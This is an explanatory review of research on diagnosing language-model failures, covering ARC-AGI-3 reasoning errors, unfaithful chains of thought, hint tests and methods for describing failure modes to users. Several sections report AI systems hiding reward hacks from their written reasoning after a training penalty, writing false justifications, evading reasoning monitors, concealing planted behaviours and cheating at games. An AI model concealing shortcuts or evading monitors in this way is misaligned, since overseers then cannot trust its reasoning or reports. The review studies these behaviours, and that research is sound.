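The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning: "The central object might be the ball."

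In the third failure mode, a model won a level without understanding the game. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, on the theory that a click teleported the active character. The game actually requires pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was easy enough to win anyway. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

This last case is the best evidence that written reasoning can be informative. The model's false belief is visible in its reasoning but not in its score for the first level, and its useless clicks on the next level are what someone with that belief would try.

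#### How much of the analysis was automated?

The ARC Prize Foundation manually wrote a winning strategy for each game as a reference. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, then compared the models' reasoning with these strategies to look for failure modes. After further comparisons across games and models, a person checked the findings by hand. The foundation does not report how many runs show each failure mode or how many of the agents' findings the person rejected.

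The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker than for Opus. The standard tests did not return its reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to elicit more explicit descriptions of what it thought was happening. Those descriptions come from different runs than the official score, and the model may have written some of them only because this mode prompted it to. The remark about Breakout begins with "Then again, it could be more like", which suggests it was one guess among several. The remark would be stronger evidence if the model's next moves made sense only in Breakout.

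Some failures may also have come from the test program, which discarded the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the program compacted old messages instead of deleting them. Lost messages can't explain the false belief about teleporting, because Opus formed it within 37 actions. They are a more plausible cause in another game, where Opus discovered the key rule of the second level at step 227 but later began to rely on rules it had made up. If a model has no record of an observation, it can't write that it has forgotten it, so a reader would probably attribute the failure to the model's reasoning.

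#### Newer models

The best models have largely overcome these failures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that preserves its reasoning between requests, and there it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The foundation can't see the preserved reasoning, so the remaining failures in the better setup would be harder to explain. The notes from the standard setup are readable, but only with effort. For example, one note contains "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which is a plan for three changes to two colored mechanisms.

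### Contradictory answers with plausible arguments

Written reasoning that leaves out what determined the answer can look just as informative as reasoning that includes it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by asking models both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" If X and Y differ, the correct answer to exactly one of these questions is yes, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once. Researchers can therefore detect the failure without a reference answer.

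In one example, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Either argument might convince someone who read it alone. The model answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 out of 200 to the second.

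The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions about such things as the locations of places and the release dates of films. Each model answered each question 10 times, so a consistent model would give 10 yeses and 10 noes per pair. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- At least 15 of the 20 answers were the same.
- Over all questions of that type, the share of yes answers was at least 5 percentage points away from 50%.
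- The pair leaned in the same direction as the questions of that type.

The last two conditions separate a general preference for yes or no from confusion about two particular things.

Arcuschin and colleagues define the first condition as a gap of at least 50 percentage points between the model's accuracies on the two questions, which seems to require the right answers. It doesn't, as long as every response is a yes or a no. Let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of yes answers to the two questions. If X is larger, the accuracies are y₁ and 1 − y₂. If Y is larger, they are 1 − y₁ and y₂. In both cases, the gap is

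|y₁ + y₂ − 1|.

For the river and the salt flat, with all other answers counted as yes, y₁ is 0.01 and y₂ is 0.37, so the gap is 62 points. Calculating it requires no knowledge of either place.

The test does miss consistent errors. A model that has the release dates of two films the wrong way round answers both questions wrongly without contradicting itself. The two questions must also be true opposites, because "no" is correct both times if the films came out on the same day. This was a serious problem in practice. In earlier versions of the study, between 3.2% and 19.6% of pairs were flagged, depending on the model, and better filtering of ambiguous questions reduced this to between 0.04% and 13.5%:

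| Target model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The lowest figure is two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the data is still ambiguous, so small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. When they collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

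More reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more flagged pairs with a limit of 64,000 tokens than with a limit of 1,024. On some questions, it declined to answer for lack of information at the lower limit but made up reasons for a yes or a no at the higher one.

#### Is the reasoning unfaithful or just wrong?

A contradiction proves that one answer is wrong, but not that the model chose the answer first and then looked for an argument. Changing the order of the question may change which facts the model recalls. It might recall one release date for a film in the first question and another in the second, and derive each answer from the date it recalled. Its written reasoning would then accurately describe how it got from the date to the answer, but not why it recalled that date.

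This explanation could cover many of the cases. In the median model with enough flagged pairs to analyze, the facts changed but the argument stayed the same in 52% of pairs. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but argued differently, as with the river and the salt flat, so a difference in recall can't explain those pairs. The researchers could also partly predict the bias from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning. That is good evidence of an influence missing from the written reasoning, though Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the direction of cause and effect.

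A different problem appears in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that n = 1 works, tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, and then ruled out every larger n by citing a "careful examination of the constraints" that it had not written. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, so a system that checks only answers would not flag this solution. In a separate chat, the same model judged the step to be invalid.

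#### Hints

Researchers also test faithfulness by planting a hint about the answer in the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reviews several of these tests. In Anthropic's April 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

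These percentages probably overstate the problem. Exame also reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Claims about progress also need care. One comparison found reasoning models much more faithful than others, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that it used only one benchmark and only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

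Karvonen and colleagues found many unfaithful chains of thought in a reasoning model without planting artificial hints. They used CHIVE, their system for testing causes by editing prompts. In some cases, the model's stated reason was wrong. In others, it gave no false reason but left out an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what it would do, and a judge looking for wrong statements would miss the problem.

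### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

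Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), measured open discussion of shortcuts by the frequency of words related to hacking. That frequency fell by 61% over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

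Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number rose by 26% along with the signs of them:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking more shortcuts than before. But counting only the shortcuts mentioned in its reasoning would show a drop of about 10%, and using a program to search for telltale words would suggest a drop of 61%.

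In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run with the penalty was small and not used for any production model.

ErrorMap and the judges that look for decisive steps read chains of thought without changing the target model. The danger comes when a developer uses their verdicts as a training signal, because the model can then improve its score by writing reasoning that the judge rates highly. A falling count of "logical reasoning errors" after such training could mean better reasoning or just smoother text. To tell which, the developer would need a measure that doesn't depend on the text, such as whether the program passes tests the model has never seen.

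Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. That may not be enough to keep a model's written reasoning accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a KL penalty, a common training term that keeps a model's output close to that of an earlier version, had a similar effect. A model trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while writing in its reasoning that it was solving the actual problem.

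### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Researchers who defend the use of chains of thought reply that a model can leave out or invent reasoning only when it doesn't need the text to find the answer. Comparing two release dates takes little computation, so the model may find the answer before it writes anything. In a long calculation, however, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, because it can do only so much computation per token. If it wrote something else, it wouldn't have the results it needs for the next steps. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, replicated experiments by Google DeepMind that distinguish chains of thought the model needs to find the answer from those it doesn't.

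If this argument is right, it should be hard for models to manipulate their reasoning on difficult tasks. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test of this from March 2026. Researchers gave more than 13 models instructions about their chain of thought, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most were below 10%. The models were much better at following such instructions in their final answers, with success rates of 38% to 69%. They controlled their reasoning less well on harder tasks and in longer chains of thought, as the argument implies.

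The test measures whether a model can obey an instruction about its wording, not whether its reasoning is faithful. A model that can't avoid the word "chromosome" could still fail to mention a hint. The low success rates are also out of date. Forkast reports that control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra also uses recurrent depth, a design that produces much less legible reasoning. A network that can do more of its work before writing a token needs to write less of that work down.

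The evidence from Gemini 4 Argon is more favorable to the argument. According to thezvi's summary of Google's findings, Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. This suggests that the model relies partly on its written reasoning to do those tasks.

There is also direct evidence that reading the text can help. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for shortcuts in a stronger model's programming work. GPT-4o could be far more effective when it read the stronger model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

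A recent British test had the opposite result. According to Exame, the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a record of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. The reasoning may have contained persuasive excuses, or the extra text may have made the evidence harder to find. Showing the monitor equally long but irrelevant text in place of the reasoning would help to distinguish these explanations.

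Even when a model needs its written reasoning, the text may explain only part of a failure. If a model writes 3 × 7 = 22 and uses the 22 in every later line, the slip clearly caused the wrong answer, but the text doesn't show why the model made it. The Putnam solution also shows that a model may not need its written reasoning even on a difficult problem, because the model could reach the right answer without the argument it claimed to have made.

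### Testing an explanation read from a trace

A second judge's agreement adds little evidence for an explanation, because both judges read the same trace and may find the same false explanation convincing. An explanation based on a trace needs a causal test, like any other proposed cause.

Sometimes a researcher can correct a suspect sentence in a model's reasoning and compare reruns with and without the correction, as with a suspect step in an agent run. Companies often don't let users edit their models' reasoning, but researchers can still resample the model's actions. Gerson and Aditya used this method to study why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at chess and tic-tac-toe.

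A researcher could also change the task by rewording the questions that got contradictory answers as "Which is larger, X or Y?", which removes the choice between yes and no. If the model then answers correctly with X and Y in either order, it can recall the facts, and the yes-or-no form of the question becomes the more likely cause of the contradictions.

Opus's false belief about teleporting would be equally easy to test. The researcher could start many runs at the second level with Opus's earlier notes, adding the sentence "Clicking does not teleport the character" to half of them and an equally long but irrelevant sentence to the other half. The correction should not mention pushing or matching shapes, because that would reveal the solution. If Opus wins more often with the correction, the belief was part of the reason it lost. If it stops clicking on the targets but still loses, the belief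 explains the clicks but not the loss.

These experiments can show what changes a model's behavior. As Arcuschin and colleagues note, consistent behavior is necessary but not sufficient for the written reasoning to match the computation inside the network. Testing whether they match requires intervening on the network itself, as in the experiments on Llama's neurons and attention heads.

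## Do automatic methods find known failure modes, and do the explanations help people?

If people know a model's failure modes, they should be better at deciding when to ignore its answers. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with IntegrAI, a program that looks for groups of cases in which people should rely on an AI system more or less than they do, and describes each group in words. Lessons based on these descriptions helped people spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, but did not help them answer MMLU questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out why.

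### The result to be explained

In the traffic light task, people who saw an image-recognition model's verdict were right 77.2% of the time without the lessons and 82.6% with them. The MMLU results were different:

| Who answered | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 72.9% |
| People alone | 52.8% |
| People who saw the model's answers | 75.0% |
| The same, after the lessons | 74.4% |
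| The same, without lessons but with advice next to the questions | 69.8% |

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Judging by the reported standard errors, the true effect of the lessons could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 4. All participants had also read a card about the model's performance, so even those without lessons knew something about the model.

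Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The model was 20 points better than the participants, which left them little to add, and its one-sentence explanations often revealed uncertainty. Stringham and colleagues consider three others: GPT-3.5 Turbo may have no failure modes worth teaching, IntegrAI may describe failure modes badly, or accuracy may be the wrong measure of what people learned.

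### Which failure modes are worth teaching?

Stringham and colleagues judge a failure mode by two numbers. Let W be the set of questions the model gets wrong, C the set it gets right, and G the set of questions that fit the failure mode's description. Then

coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|.

Coverage is the share of all errors that fall within a failure mode, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers per right answer within it. Suppose a model gets 200 questions wrong and 800 right, and a failure mode includes 40 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. Its coverage is 40/200 = 0.2 and its error ratio is 40/60 ≈ 0.67. The model fails 40% of the questions in this failure mode, twice its overall rate.

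People will rarely need a warning about a failure mode with low coverage. If a failure mode has a low error ratio, a warning about it steers people away from a model that is usually right. A description like "complex problem solving" may cover most of the errors but also many correct answers.

Stringham and colleagues derived known failure modes from labels that people had already given to the questions. MMLU labels each question with a subject. MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, links each problem to one of 49 educational standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. A label counts as a known failure mode if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning the model fails at least a third of the questions with that label.

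By this rule, GPT-4o has one failure mode on MathCAMPS, which accounts for 11% of its errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo has five, which together account for 38%. On MMLU, two health subjects and all five mathematics subjects are failure modes for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stringham and colleagues conclude that a lack of failure modes does not explain why the lessons failed.

That is probably right, but a fixed cutoff makes failure modes too easy to find in weak models. If a model gets 35% of all questions wrong, even a random group of questions has an expected error ratio of 0.54. The five mathematics subjects all lead to the same advice, which is not to use GPT-3.5 Turbo for mathematics. Comparing each group's error ratio with the model's overall ratio would avoid the problem with a fixed cutoff.

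Stringham and colleagues also excluded one standard, on pairs of simultaneous linear equations, from their main results because accuracy on it was 0%. Models of this generation could usually solve simple pairs, so the 0% may be due to a grading error.

### Four ways to describe the failures

Stringham and colleagues tested four methods, all of which used GPT-4o to write the descriptions:

- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions that the target model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
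- D5 compares the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones. GPT-4o proposes differences, then checks on a sample of questions how often each proposed description fits either group.
- IntegrAI looks for regions of similar embeddings in which the model often fails. GPT-4o describes a region and then revises the description using counterexamples, such as questions that fit the description but lie outside the region.
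- Mapper graphs divide the embeddings into small overlapping clusters and link those that overlap. The program merges linked clusters that contain errors as long as this raises the product of coverage and error ratio, and GPT-4o describes the results.

The product used for mapper graphs favors large groups. In the example with 200 errors, it is 0.13 for the failure mode but 0.25 for the entire set of questions, which is not a failure mode. The program can still find smaller groups because it merges clusters one pair at a time and stops when the product no longer rises.

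An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known failure mode, from 1 (no match) through 3 (moderate match) to 5 (perfect match). Each known failure mode gets the score of its best match, and Stringham and colleagues call the average of these scores "recall". o3-mini's scores agreed closely with a person's on the descriptions from direct prompting.

They also ran each method with the target model's chains of thought added to the questions. The table shows recall without and with them:

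| Target model and questions | Known failure modes | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 → 3.67 | 2.67 → 1.33 | 3.00 → 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 → 3.13 | 2.40 → 2.80 | 3.13 → 2.80 | 3.00 → 3.53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 → 3.48 | 3.29 → 2.81 | 3.00 → 2.71 | 3.62 → 3.09 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 → 3.00 | 3.33 → 2.42 | 3.00 → 3.25 | 3.67 → 3.33 |
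| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 → 3.86 | 3.43 → 3.00 | 3.05 → 2.91 | 3.00 → 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 → 4.40 | 2.93 → 2.93 | 2.40 → 3.07 | 4.53 → 3.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 → 2.17 | 2.83 → 1.50 | 2.67 → 2.83 | 1.67 → 1.83 |

Direct prompting did best on average, and IntegrAI never scored above 3.25. When Stringham and colleagues inspected the descriptions, they found that those scoring 4 were usually detailed enough to teach, while those scoring 3 often left out something important. They conclude that poor descriptions may be why Mozannar and colleagues' lessons failed.

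Even a broad description can score 3. IntegrAI got a 3 for abstract algebra with a description about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning". Claude 3 Opus's four known failure modes all involve fractions, and the phrase "requires addition of fractions" scored 3, 2, 3 and 3 against them. That phrase alone would give a recall of 2.75, higher than D5's recall for Opus when D5 had the chains of thought.

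IntegrAI had already done badly in a test by its developers, Mozannar and colleagues. They simulated people and AI systems with known strengths and weaknesses and measured how well IntegrAI's regions matched the true ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.17 on MMLU and 0.02 and 0.07 on two sets of images. By this measure, the regions were mostly wrong even before the description step.

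Direct prompting may succeed partly because of MathCAMPS, which has an average of 100 problems per standard. If the problems are spread evenly, the standards with the most errors also have the highest error ratios, so GPT-4o can find them without seeing any correct answers. In a less balanced benchmark, it could easily mistake a common topic for a weakness.

Adding chains of thought lowered recall in 15 of the 27 comparisons and raised it in 10. Where recall fell, the descriptions tended to mention a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of a mathematical topic. Some of these descriptions may have been closer to the cause of the errors, but they could not improve recall because the test's labels contain only topics.

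The averages come from three runs of the judge on the same descriptions, not three runs of each method, so they don't measure how much the results would change if GPT-4o wrote new descriptions. Stringham and colleagues also gave three of the methods the number of failure modes to look for, which a real user wouldn't know.

### Planted weaknesses and newer models

A researcher who plants a weakness knows the right answer without relying on existing labels. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced D5 in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* and used this approach to test whether it could recover known differences between two artificial collections of text. They warn that D5 finds correlations, not causes.

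Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, simulated the test results of a hypothetical model. They chose 10 weaknesses for each of two sets of questions, then generated right and wrong answers so that the model tended to do worse on questions involving those weaknesses. Their own method, also called EvalTree, arranges the skills a benchmark tests in a tree, from broad to narrow, and reports the branches where the model performs significantly poorly.

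Zeng and colleagues compared the questions that fit a method's descriptions with those that fit the planted weaknesses. The F1 score combines precision P with recall R, here in the usual sense and not Stringham and colleagues':

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the planted weaknesses cover 100 questions and the descriptions pick out 80, of which 60 are right, P is 60/80 = 0.75, R is 60/100 = 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. Unlike the scale from 1 to 5, F1 falls when a description is too broad. EvalTree beat the best scores of two other methods, TextDiff and QualEval, at most lengths of the weakness list. But the test suits EvalTree, because the planted weaknesses were skills and EvalTree sorts questions by skill.

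Other researchers have planted faults in working models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (2026), a language model looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, which are not language models. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest planted reversal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to admit to them. An AI agent's success at finding the behaviors varied greatly with the training method used to plant them. A method that finds planted faults may therefore do much worse on faults that arise in ordinary training. Neither study planted reasoning errors in a language model, which would be the most relevant test here.

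The models in Stringham and colleagues' study are several generations old. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without using topic labels. An LLM proposes ways to divide a benchmark's questions into groups, and the program keeps the division that best separates questions models do well on from those they do badly on. It then repeats this within each group. Chen and colleagues built the groups from 1,500 questions per benchmark, then used another 1,500 to check whether models still did badly on the same groups.

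On MMLU-Pro, the two rankings of weak groups had correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 for the five models tested. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement if the rankings are short. With four groups, two rankings that differ only by a swap of adjacent groups have a correlation of 0.80, and a random order does at least that well one time in six.

A stable weakness can also be too small to matter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.2% on MMLU-Pro and only 1.6 points less on its weak groups, an error ratio of about 0.18, far below the cutoff of 0.5. GPT-5.4, however, scored 73% on BIG-Bench Hard and about 41% on its weak groups, an error ratio of more than 1.4. Newer models can still have weaknesses worth teaching, but whether they do depends heavily on the benchmark.

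Rare failure modes also require large samples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed agent runs into 11 categories and 26 narrower types. Random samples of 50 runs contained all the categories but only 81% of the narrower types, and samples of 2,000 runs still occasionally missed a type. A failure mode that accounts for 1 in 1,000 failures has a 5% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 50 failures and an 86% chance in a sample of 2,000. A method would usually need several cases to recognize a pattern.

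### Can people predict when the model will fail?

To benefit from a lesson in Mozannar and colleagues' study, a person had to recognize that a question fitted the description, ignore the model's answer and find the right answer alone. Suppose the model gets 45% of the questions on some topic right and the person gets 40%. Someone who correctly learns that the model is weak on this topic, and so stops relying on it, will score 5 percentage points lower there. IntegrAI is meant to advise against relying on the model only where people do better, but with people 20 points behind overall, there can't have been many such topics.

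Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people only whether they would use the model for a question. The 20 participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but in a pilot with six people, most answers were nonsense or ignored the instructions.

Participants saw 20 multiple-choice questions and answered "use AI", "don't use AI" or "uncertain" for each. They then learned the descriptions IntegrAI had produced for Mozannar and colleagues, practiced with feedback, and judged the same 20 questions again. Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants (p = 0.0009). The average gain was 20 percentage points for people without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 points for the others.

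Stringham and colleagues conclude that the lessons work and that accuracy was the wrong measure. Their evidence is weaker than these numbers make it look, because participants seem to have been graded on whether they followed the lessons rather than on whether they predicted the model's answers. For five questions that fitted none of the descriptions, the right response was "uncertain". Nobody chose it before the lessons, when participants could not have known which questions the descriptions would leave out. Afterward, 63% of the responses to these questions were "uncertain". If these were 5 of the 20 questions, they alone raised the average score by about 16 points, which could be most of the gain.

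The results by subject show how people used the descriptions:

| Subject | Right before the lessons | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People did better mostly on subjects the descriptions named. They did much worse on moral scenarios, perhaps because they applied a description of sociology questions, which the model usually gets right. In statistics, they lost marks for expecting the model to fail, presumably because a description had warned them about mathematics. The warning was reasonable, since statistics is one of the five mathematics subjects that count as failure modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo under Stringham and colleagues' rule. But the model may have been right on the particular questions they saw.

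The study had no group that saw the questions twice without lessons, and it did not measure how well participants answered the questions with the model's help. It therefore can't show that the choice of measure alone explains the difference from Mozannar and colleagues' result. A better test would use new questions, grade each prediction against the model's answer, and have the same people also answer the questions.

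### Where a model fails and why

Even a perfect recall score would show only that a method can find the topics on which a model fails. A label such as "Multiplying and dividing fractions" doesn't specify whether the model inverts the wrong fraction, loses track of a remainder or misreads the problem. A method may also find real failure modes that the labels don't cover, such as errors caused by an irrelevant number in the question. Finding these doesn't raise the recall score, and false descriptions don't lower it as long as other descriptions match the labels.

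People can judge such descriptions directly, as they did for ProbeLLM. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), annotators accepted 90% of the descriptions of agents' failure modes for the failures assigned to them, and rejected 83% of similar but wrong descriptions. The rejections are important because an annotator who accepts any plausible description would also accept most of the correct ones.

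ProbeAgent also tests whether an explained error happens again. For example, if an agent analyzed a table but never saved the report, the program writes new tasks that also require a saved file but use different data or a different format. It runs at least three such tasks and classifies the error as a general behavior of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of them. This is a good test of prediction, but every new task contains the suspected trigger. An agent that stops early on all tasks would also meet this threshold, so a causal test would also need matched tasks without the trigger.

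The 1,244 failures produced 536 descriptions, about one for every 2.3 failures. Specific descriptions can help a developer fix a particular fault, but nobody could learn all 536, and most must have very low coverage.

Recovery tests could use labels for causes instead of topics if people agreed on the causes. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports fairly good agreement (0.725, where 0 is chance) between automatically created categories and experts' labels of agents' errors, though the categories were broad areas of failure. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of 11 languages judged a more specific cause, whether a model had noticed a necessary detail in a mathematics problem and then dropped or misused it. Their agreement was only 0.09, although they agreed almost perfectly (0.93) on whether the final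 answer was right.

The low agreement came mostly from the instructions. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66. When Claude received the same definition and example as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Clear definitions can therefore make cause labels usable, at least for this cause. But half of the failures in Beesetty's data showed signs of more than one cause, so a fair recovery test would have to accept several answers per failure.

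Knowing which topics a model is weak on can be enough to choose better training problems for it. Zeng and colleagues used EvalTree's list of weaknesses to generate extra training problems for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on these problems raised its accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics problems. They also worked better than problems based on TextDiff's and QualEval's lists, so the benefit did not come merely from having more specific topics.

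A developer who trusts such a list without checking it may still fix the wrong thing. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, EvalTree found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on questions about sensitive subjects. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters had tended to prefer the models that complied over those that refused.
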